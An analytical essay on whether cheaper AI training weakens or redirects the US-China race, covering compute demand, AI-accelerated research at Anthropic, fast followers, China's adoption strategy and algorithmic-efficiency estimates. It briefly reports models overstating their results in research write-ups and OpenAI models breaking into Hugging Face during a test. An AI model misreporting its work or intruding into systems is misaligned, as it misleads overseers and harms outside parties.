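The firm performs more AI tasks in every row, so growing use of AI doesn't by itself show that demand for chips will grow. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm halves its operations. Without the extra tasks, it would have cut them by three quarters, so the rebound cancels a third of the saving. With an elasticity of 2, the firm needs almost four times as many operations, and investors who sold Nvidia would have made a mistake.

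Epoch AI argues that the elasticity depends mostly on whether AI can do people's jobs. Wages account for about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware for about 0.6%. If AI could replace human workers across the economy, firms would have reason to spend their wage budgets on compute instead, which would raise compute spending a hundredfold even before any economic growth. If AI stalls at the level of early 2025 chatbots, most people will soon have as much access to chatbots as they want, and further efficiency gains will mainly reduce the number of chips in use.

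Computing was a gross substitute for decades and then stopped being one. The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets became saturated, since a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one. The rebound argument does not rule out the same change for AI.

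### Spending since early 2025

Epoch AI's main evidence was that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold in the deep-learning era, while the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. This refutes the claim that efficiency gains always reduce spending. It doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, because companies might have spent even more if their methods had stayed poor. The causal claim depends on whether better methods make large training runs more worthwhile.

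Spending has kept growing since then. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the number of operations a dollar buys still doubles every two years, as it did up to 2021, spending on chips has grown about 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the next generation of frontier training runs will cost at least twice as much as the current one.

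The growth in chip sales has slowed, however, from roughly sixfold in 2023. A saturated market would produce such a slowdown, but so would a shortage of factories and electricity. A shortage is the better explanation because AI companies' revenue is growing fast, which would be unlikely if customers were running out of uses for AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

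The revenue figures also suggest an elasticity above one, since customers spent more in total while prices for a given quality of model fell steeply. Part of the increase must come from better models that can do new things, so the figures don't isolate the effect of price. But the cause of the increase hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to buy more chips.

### A year of progress without much larger runs

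Epoch AI notes that models' abilities improved over roughly the course of 2025 without much growth in training compute. This fits poorly with the view that developers put their savings into larger runs. Epoch AI thinks better data most likely explains the improvement.

Defenders of the view can reply that the money went to other uses of compute, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models for customers or staff). The final training run was a small part of a developer's total compute even in early 2025. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, while Amodei cites reports that the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. The comparison is rough because those chips last for years and do other work, but the gap is large enough that a lot of spending could be missing from the compute figure for a single model.

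Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Much of the growth came from newer chips that run agents better, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

There is less evidence for experiments and reinforcement learning because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If every frontier company published such figures for several years, outsiders could check whether spending shifted to these uses or whether efficiency gains made larger runs unnecessary.

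If the reply is right, the view has to be about a developer's total compute, since its largest run can stay the same size while its other compute use grows. Money also still matters if better data explains the progress. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. But a lead in data may be harder to keep than a lead in chips. A follower can get some of the benefit of a strong model's training data by distilling the model, whereas it can't get chips that way.

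### AI systems as researchers

Amodei wrote in the 2025 essay that a temporary American lead might become durable, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems. By late 2026 this had become the most important argument for the view. Finding efficiency gains consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and AI agents now do a good deal of this work. A developer with more chips can run more agents and more experiments, then use the gains they find to run still more.

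In July, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much this helps at Anthropic, where researchers were producing about eight times as much code with AI. Because coding is only part of the job, METR used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which output is a product of inputs raised to fixed powers. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code raises their total output by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.83. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier.

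A fuller study followed in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

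The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and reports that the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, the company has methods its rivals lack, as the view requires. But the methods may be less valuable than the redactions suggest, since a company has little to lose by redacting too much.

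Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, so that effective compute grows 40-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so effective compute would have to grow 1,600-fold (40 × 40). If training compute still grows only fourfold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 400, which is 2.6 years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

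Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute for experiments stays fixed, labour has to increase by a factor of 2.6 squared, or almost seven. Cotra's own range is four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, which raises Cotra's best guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

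Models have done less well on tests of the inventive part of research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

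This is compatible with METR's finding. A company in which people choose the ideas and AI does most of the coding and testing could move twice as fast, even if its models rarely produce good ideas. But the speed-up would have a limit, because once the AI's part takes almost no time, the pace depends on how fast the people work.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

The advantage could grow without limit only if AI also took over the research work that people do, and each gain enabled enough research to produce the next. Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, $r$, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by $2^r$.

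A simplified case shows why the dividing line is at one. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and a doubling of efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. Write $A$ for efficiency, $R$ for the total research done so far and $c$ for a constant:

$$A = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = cA = cR^{\,r}$$

Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months. With $r = 2$, the next two take six and three months, and progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it. With $r = 0.5$, they take about 17 and 24 months, so progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. With $r = 1$, every doubling takes 12 months.

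Epoch AI reports that published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of one, and thinks they contain two errors with opposite effects. Many are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, but Epoch AI's best guess is now closer to tenfold, which would raise $r$. Some of the gains credited to researchers in these estimates also came partly from larger training runs, because some methods work better at larger scale. Correcting for this would lower $r$. On balance, Epoch AI leans against a runaway acceleration. It gives about a 15% chance to the extreme case, in which automated research makes methods 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

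METR's doubling doesn't settle the value of $r$, because adding a lot of AI labour would speed up research for a while even if $r$ were well below one. Further acceleration over the next few years with little growth in compute would be much stronger evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

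### Experiments need compute

The main objection to a runaway speed-up is that AI researchers would run out of chips for their experiments. Small experiments are not always enough, because many ideas that work in them fail in a full-sized model. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Some ideas show little benefit until someone tries them in a large model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits were not apparent. It became important as models grew.

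Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models since 2017 and concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. The team also tested some methods on a smaller version of GPT-2. Three methods that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. At large scale, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50. The comparison is uneven, because the transformer figure comes from the literature and the experiments used only one small model.

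Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they needed frontier-scale runs, progress should have slowed as such runs became rarer, but it did not. Josephson replies that what counts as "small" has changed. A leading company's small experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most other researchers have. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement less important for a race between countries. Even if frontier-scale runs are unnecessary, a company that can run a thousand medium-sized experiments will find more than one that can run a hundred.

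The same objection applies to METR's 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but research compute is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a model in which

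$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Suppose software progress becomes 2.6 times as fast. If research compute stayed the same, labour must have risen almost sixfold. If compute and labour grew by the same factor, each rose only 2.6-fold, and labour accounts for little more than half of the gain. Tadepalli estimates that AI's own share is below half. That estimate is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, so data on the company's research compute could prove it wrong.

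Tadepalli's correction strengthens the case that leaders stay ahead. AI systems that do research need chips, and so do their experiments. The more the speed-up depends on compute for experiments, the harder it is for a developer with little compute to copy, even if its AI researchers are equally good. Chinese companies have fairly good AI researchers because they can use their own open-weight models, which are only some months behind, but they lack a comparable number of chips to run them on.

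If only the leader sped up, the follower's lag would grow, though slowly at first. In the earlier case of 12-fold yearly growth, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is 11 months behind. Suppose the leader's pace then doubles, so that its effective compute grows 144-fold a year, while the follower's pace stays the same. After one year the lag is still less than 12 months, because the follower is only then reaching levels that the leader passed around the time it sped up. After two years the lag is almost 18 months, and it grows by six months each year after that.

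If Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025 and China has nothing similar, the Chinese lag should grow noticeably during 2027. Estimates of the lag made in the second half of 2026 range from six to nine months, too wide a spread to tell whether it has started to grow.

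## The view that cheapness weakens or redirects the race

Both arguments so far depend on developers and governments continuing to try to build the best model in the world. Cheaper training could weaken their motive to do so. If a rival can match a new model within months and charge much less, the developer may not recover the cost of building it. A government might also decide that cheap models are good enough for most purposes and put its effort into using them.

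### What a shorter head start does to investment

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model. After running costs, the model earns $150 million a month until a follower matches it, and then competition drives those earnings to zero. With a 12-month lead, the company earns $1.8 billion and makes a profit of $800 million. With a six-month lead, it earns $900 million and loses $100 million. It needs a lead of just under seven months to break even.

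The company could also train a cheaper model. Suppose the monthly margin grows with the square root of the training budget, so that four times the budget earns twice the margin. If the company spends *F* billion dollars and has the model to itself for *T* months, its profit in billions is

$$\pi = 0.15\,T\sqrt{F} - F$$

and the budget that maximises it is

$$F^* = (0.075\,T)^2$$

This comes to about $810 million for 12 months and $200 million for six, so halving the exclusive period cuts the best budget by three quarters. The square root is only an illustration, but halving the period cuts the budget by more than half for any power between zero and one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, so a cut like that would slow that progress.

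However, efficiency gains can also lower the leader's costs. If the training cost in the first example falls by half along with the exclusive period, the company spends $500 million and takes in $900 million, the same 80% return as before. Whether the leader's costs fall depends on what customers pay for. If they pay to have a particular job done, better methods make it cheaper to train a model that can do it. If they pay only to have something better than everyone else has, shared methods don't help the leader, because they improve rivals' models too.

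Distillation hurts the leader in both cases, since it helps the follower catch up without making frontier training cheaper. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models this contest and finds that a large enough penalty deters distillation completely, provided someone can detect it reliably. However, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, points out in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that large distillation campaigns are hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

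### How long a leader has

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, from August to December 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time and had about $2 billion left after paying for the compute to run its models. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At about $500 million a month, it would have needed ten months to earn back that spending.

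The estimate is rough because the revenue comes from all of OpenAI's products and some of the research will also benefit later models. Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because even an unprofitable model can attract customers and help a company raise money for the next one.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and Google is not a cheap follower. It has as much reason as OpenAI to spend heavily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that a frontier model would keep about 8% of its original share of paid use after a year if nothing offset its losses to other products. Newer models from rival developers account for four fifths of the loss. If American rivals catch up in three months and Chinese ones in six to nine, the leader has usually lost its exclusive position before the Chinese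 model arrives.

Competitors that follow at low cost can still reduce what a model earns after that. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18–38 billion by 2030, while a developer can reproduce "good enough" ability for about $5 million by building on open-weight models. Leading developers then depend on the minority of customers who need the best models. Such a market could support fewer frontier developers than today's, though the scenario rests on several uncertain assumptions, including a lasting shortage of memory chips.

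### Slower spending or faster releases

A company with little time to profit from a model might respond by releasing the next one sooner. Its existing profit may disappear whether or not it builds a new model, so it has to compare the return on building one with what happens if it doesn't. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI companies "cannot stop and harvest" for this reason. They have to put their earnings into the next training run because their competitors will catch up if they slow down.

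Economic theory supports both responses. *Is AI like disk drives?* cites research on technology races in which trailing firms may innovate more than the leader. One reason is that a leader's new product takes sales from its old one, while a follower has fewer sales to lose. More followers could therefore mean more total effort. But in a model where two developers choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices, *Power Couple?* (2026) finds that competition can lower the return on extra capability.

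Anthropic's accounts fit the idea that competition keeps companies spending. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025 but 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's share prospectus. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the spring, and has committed more than $530 billion to compute over the next eight to ten years. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

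So one of the leaders chose to spend far more while cheap Chinese models were only months behind. This is strong evidence against the claim that fast followers have already weakened investment, but it doesn't show what would happen in a worse market, where customers might be less willing to pay for the best model. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow to 45% over three months in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz mainly blames its weaker models and strong competition from OpenAI.

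Companies don't always rush to release, either. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightly restricted access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Whatever the motive, Anthropic gave up some of the time it had to sell the model widely without an equal competitor.

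Leading developers also disagree about how much of a threat open-weight models are. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Chinese companies dominate the field, but Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, while Anthropic declined. Google and OpenAI release some open-weight models themselves, so they had other reasons to sign, but companies that most feared cheap followers would probably have welcomed restrictions.

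The worked example also treats each model as a separate product, but a company or country that expects a short lead to become permanent may accept almost any loss on a single model. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes how a leader in highly general AI could make its lead permanent by using the AI widely, earning more and reinvesting the earnings in better AI. In the same framework, rivals that can imitate and invest fast enough shrink the lead instead. Cheap imitation would therefore discourage a leader most if it also ended the leader's hope of a permanent lead.

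### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

States care about more than the profit on a model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain wealth and power mainly by using a new technology across the economy, and less by inventing it first. In one of Ding's cases, the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy, largely because its firms spread machine tools and mechanical engineering through many industries.

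The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, applies the argument to AI. It sees no finish line that would give the winner supreme power, and doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict. If that is right, a country can let its rival pay to develop frontier models and concentrate on using slightly worse but much cheaper ones. The access effect makes this option more attractive every year.

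Ding's argument doesn't necessarily favour China. In earlier work, Ding found that China was worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. His argument is also based on technologies that took decades to spread, and AI could be different if a short lead allows a country to automate research or break into its rival's networks.

### What China is doing

China's government has made the use of AI a central priority. Its "AI+" initiative of August 2025 sets a target for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which calls the targets vague. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a US House committee, Chan said that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence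 (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

Robots are an important part of this plan. China already has the factories and suppliers for electric cars, batteries and sensors, and robots use many of the same parts. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan acknowledges that American companies still lead in self-driving cars and in some of the models that control robots, but thinks they may struggle to match China's scale of production.

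Wide use could make up for weaker models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In the first loop, Chinese developers release open-weight models, other people adapt them, and the developers build on the improvements. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

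In the second loop, a manufacturer adapts a small model to its production line, the line generates data that nobody can collect from the internet, and engineers use the data to improve the model. The loop needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so restrictions on advanced chips do little to stop it. One Guangdong factory used AI and data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than $140,000 a year.

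There is much more evidence for the first loop than for the second. One factory's savings don't show that industrial data gives China a lasting advantage. Luong reports that Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". American manufacturers can also download the same Chinese models and train them on their own data.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese developers compete hard on price. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on an ability index that Luong cites. The difference can be larger between a follower and the best models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind, costs $0.87 per million output tokens, about a thirtieth of the price of GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to the essay *AI companies are already profitable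 in the way that matters*.

Rhodium Group reports that Chinese developers accounted for 41% of model downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31% for American ones. Downloads are a crude measure, because one person may download a model repeatedly and another may serve millions of customers from a single copy. Adoption by particular companies is better evidence that the models are useful.

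Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its internal AI spending even as its developers used far more tokens. It did this partly by sending engineers' requests by default to cheaper Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face first tried to use American models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to contain the attack.

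Nobody knows how common such use is. An investor at the American firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models, but this is one person's guess. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that many companies quietly use them because they cost perhaps 5% as much as American models and the work isn't very complex.

These customers may still use frontier models. Rhodium Group describes companies that use an expensive American model to plan a task and a cheaper one to carry it out. If that becomes usual, Chinese models will take much of the volume while American companies keep the most valuable work, and the leader will still have a reason to invest.

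China may also find it hard to turn the popularity of its open-weight models into power. The models bring in little direct revenue, and customers can switch to another model much more easily than they can replace hardware. Some Chinese developers have adopted stricter licences that require large commercial users to negotiate terms. They need the money partly to train better models.

### Signs that China is still racing

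Chinese developers have not settled for small, cheap models. In July 2026, Chan said that the newest Chinese models were approaching several trillion parameters, a size that many people outside China hadn't thought possible on Chinese hardware. Tang told Zhipu's staff the same month that the company was still pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that Chinese developers were "far from being able to train" models as large as the biggest American ones, for lack of compute. He reportedly described this as the main gap with America, which suggests that he is still interested in the frontier.

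Mythos also gave Beijing a new reason to care about the frontier. If an American model finds flaws in Chinese software, Chinese engineers may be unable to repair them until they have a comparable model. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency". This is a good objection to relying on cheap models, which can lower the cost of running factories but don't protect a country from attacks it can't anticipate.

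Both governments also speak of leadership. In its 2017 AI plan, China set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States must keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Edelman thinks American officials often use the race to justify policies they want for other reasons, so such statements are weak evidence of what either country will spend.

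China's emphasis on adoption is therefore better understood as a second contest than as a withdrawal from the first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis to both industry constraints and government policy, and Luong leaves open how much of it reflects preference and how much necessity.

### How to recognise a state that has stopped

It is hard to tell a country that can't get enough chips from one that doesn't want them, so the best test is what China does when it has more. Suppose its supply of AI compute triples as domestic factories expand. If developers use three times as much for training and experiments, they are still racing. If they keep that amount flat for several years and use the new chips to run models for factories, hospitals and foreign customers, China has probably chosen adoption over competing at the frontier.

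A longer Chinese lag would not be enough to show that efficiency gains had weakened or redirected the race, since export controls could also cause it. Cheaper training runs would not be enough either, because better methods might let developers spend less and still advance. Total compute for research and training is a better measure, though estimates based on released models would miss experiments and unreleased models.

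For the United States, the clearest sign that efficiency gains were weakening the race would be companies cancelling orders for training compute while demand for AI was still growing. If demand were falling too, the cause might be a recession. The government would also have to accept the cancellations, because the country would still be racing if the government paid for the next large training run itself.

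## How fast training has become cheaper, and who gains most

The three views of what cheaper training does all depend on how fast it gets cheaper and which developers get the savings. Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given ability range from less than twofold to 60-fold. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, guesses tenfold, with a wide margin of error. Large developers have benefited more from new model designs, while better data and distillation probably help smaller developers more.

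### Early measurements

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that matching the image classifier AlexNet took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012. The compute needed halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful AlexNet's original training was. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training photographs, the gain would have been 30-fold.

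Language models improved faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra resources:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y t}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text and *t* the time in years. A year of progress lowers the loss as much as multiplying the text by $e^{\beta_y/\beta}$ and the parameters by $e^{\alpha_y/\alpha}$. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the yearly gain in efficiency is the product of these two multipliers.

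The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year, and "3x a year" became the standard figure, though it covers only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on the study behind this estimate when it gives a range of two- to sixfold.

### Higher estimates since 2025

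Aaron Scher of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, studied catch-up progress in models from 2023 to 2025 and found a much higher rate. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that level. The average slope, weighted toward levels with better data, gives a 57-fold fall each year, which Scher rounds to 60. The median slope gives a 16-fold fall.

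Most of the difference between the weighted average (57-fold) and the median (16-fold) comes from one level, a score of 45, where the line implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold each year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score, using an enormous amount of compute, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. The slope stays implausibly steep even without Grok 3, because only a handful of models determine each line. Leaving out this level lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary. Scher's own overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

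Two Alibaba models illustrate such a rate. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, trained it with about a tenth of the compute, and got higher scores. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run despite being smaller, so higher running costs for users offset some of the saving in training.

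Scher also predicted that somebody would match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp within a year using a twentieth of the training compute. DeepSeek released that model in September 2025 and trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A critic who thought the method unreliable predicted a thirteenth. Both expected compute to fall by far more than threefold.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews the available estimates and gives a personal best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, including progress after pretraining, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho, who was also the lead author of the threefold estimate, warns that the new guess could change from one day to the next. It draws partly on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale of ability and estimates efficiency in several ways.

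| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 6× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2× to 400× |
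| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across levels |
| Anson Ho, personal best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The range given for Ho and colleagues is the original one. A later calculation with updated data widened it to 1.5- to 64-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses compute thresholds, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

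One reason is that Scher measured catch-up progress, which can differ from frontier progress, the rate at which better methods improve the next leading model. Measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing, for example, how well 2020 methods would have performed with a 2026 budget, and nobody ran that experiment at the time.

Catch-up is probably faster. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, often has some idea of how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model as a teacher. This last method, distillation, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It is therefore a reasonable measure of the compute a follower needs, but it exaggerates how fast the leader can advance, because distilling an existing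 model gives the leader no new ability.

Training after pretraining explains another part of the difference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models achieved about a tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Spread over two years, that is about 3.2-fold a year. Multiplied by threefold yearly progress in pretraining, it gives 9.5-fold, close to Ho's best guess. But developers can introduce reasoning only once, so the rate could fall back if nothing comparable follows.

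Later models may also score higher because their developers trained them to do well on the tests, which would make ability seem to get cheaper faster than it really does. Ho cannot say how large this effect is, but thinks it calls for only slightly more scepticism, because the newer models also do better on work that no benchmark covers.

Better data accounts for a large part of the progress at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they overlap considerably.

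This supports the argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), though Millidge also sees signs that new designs and optimisers have recently begun to contribute more. The yearly figure is low partly because the experiments leave out synthetic data, text written by experts, everything after pretraining, and improvements that work only in larger models.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a statistical problem that affects nearly every estimate from released models. Some developers have better methods than others, and this affects how much data they choose to use, but Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Suppose a developer with excellent methods can beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and therefore stops there. Its models do well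 with little data, which makes data look less useful than it is. The fitted exponent $\beta$ comes out too low, and because the yearly gain depends on $\beta_y/\beta$, progress looks too fast. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, $\beta$ comes out too high and progress looks too slow.

Experiments that hold methods fixed give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and slow progress from threefold a year to about 12% a year. That correction is almost certainly too large. Patel and Han avoided the selection problem by choosing the budgets and methods themselves, and they still measured progress of 57% a year in very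 small models. Ho and colleagues attribute their low $\beta$ to the size of the models in their data. Even so, the threefold figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

The price of running models is probably a poor check on estimates of how fast training has become cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls 3.2-fold a year among open models. It treats the similarity to the pretraining rate as agreement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the similarity is a coincidence, because running costs fall mostly because of distillation. The second reading is more convincing, since a developer can spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run, and the price of a fixed ability can then fall while training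 gets no more efficient.

### What the rate implies about China's lag

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The cost of training a model with a fixed ability falls about 15-fold a year if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and about 4.5-fold if it grows threefold.

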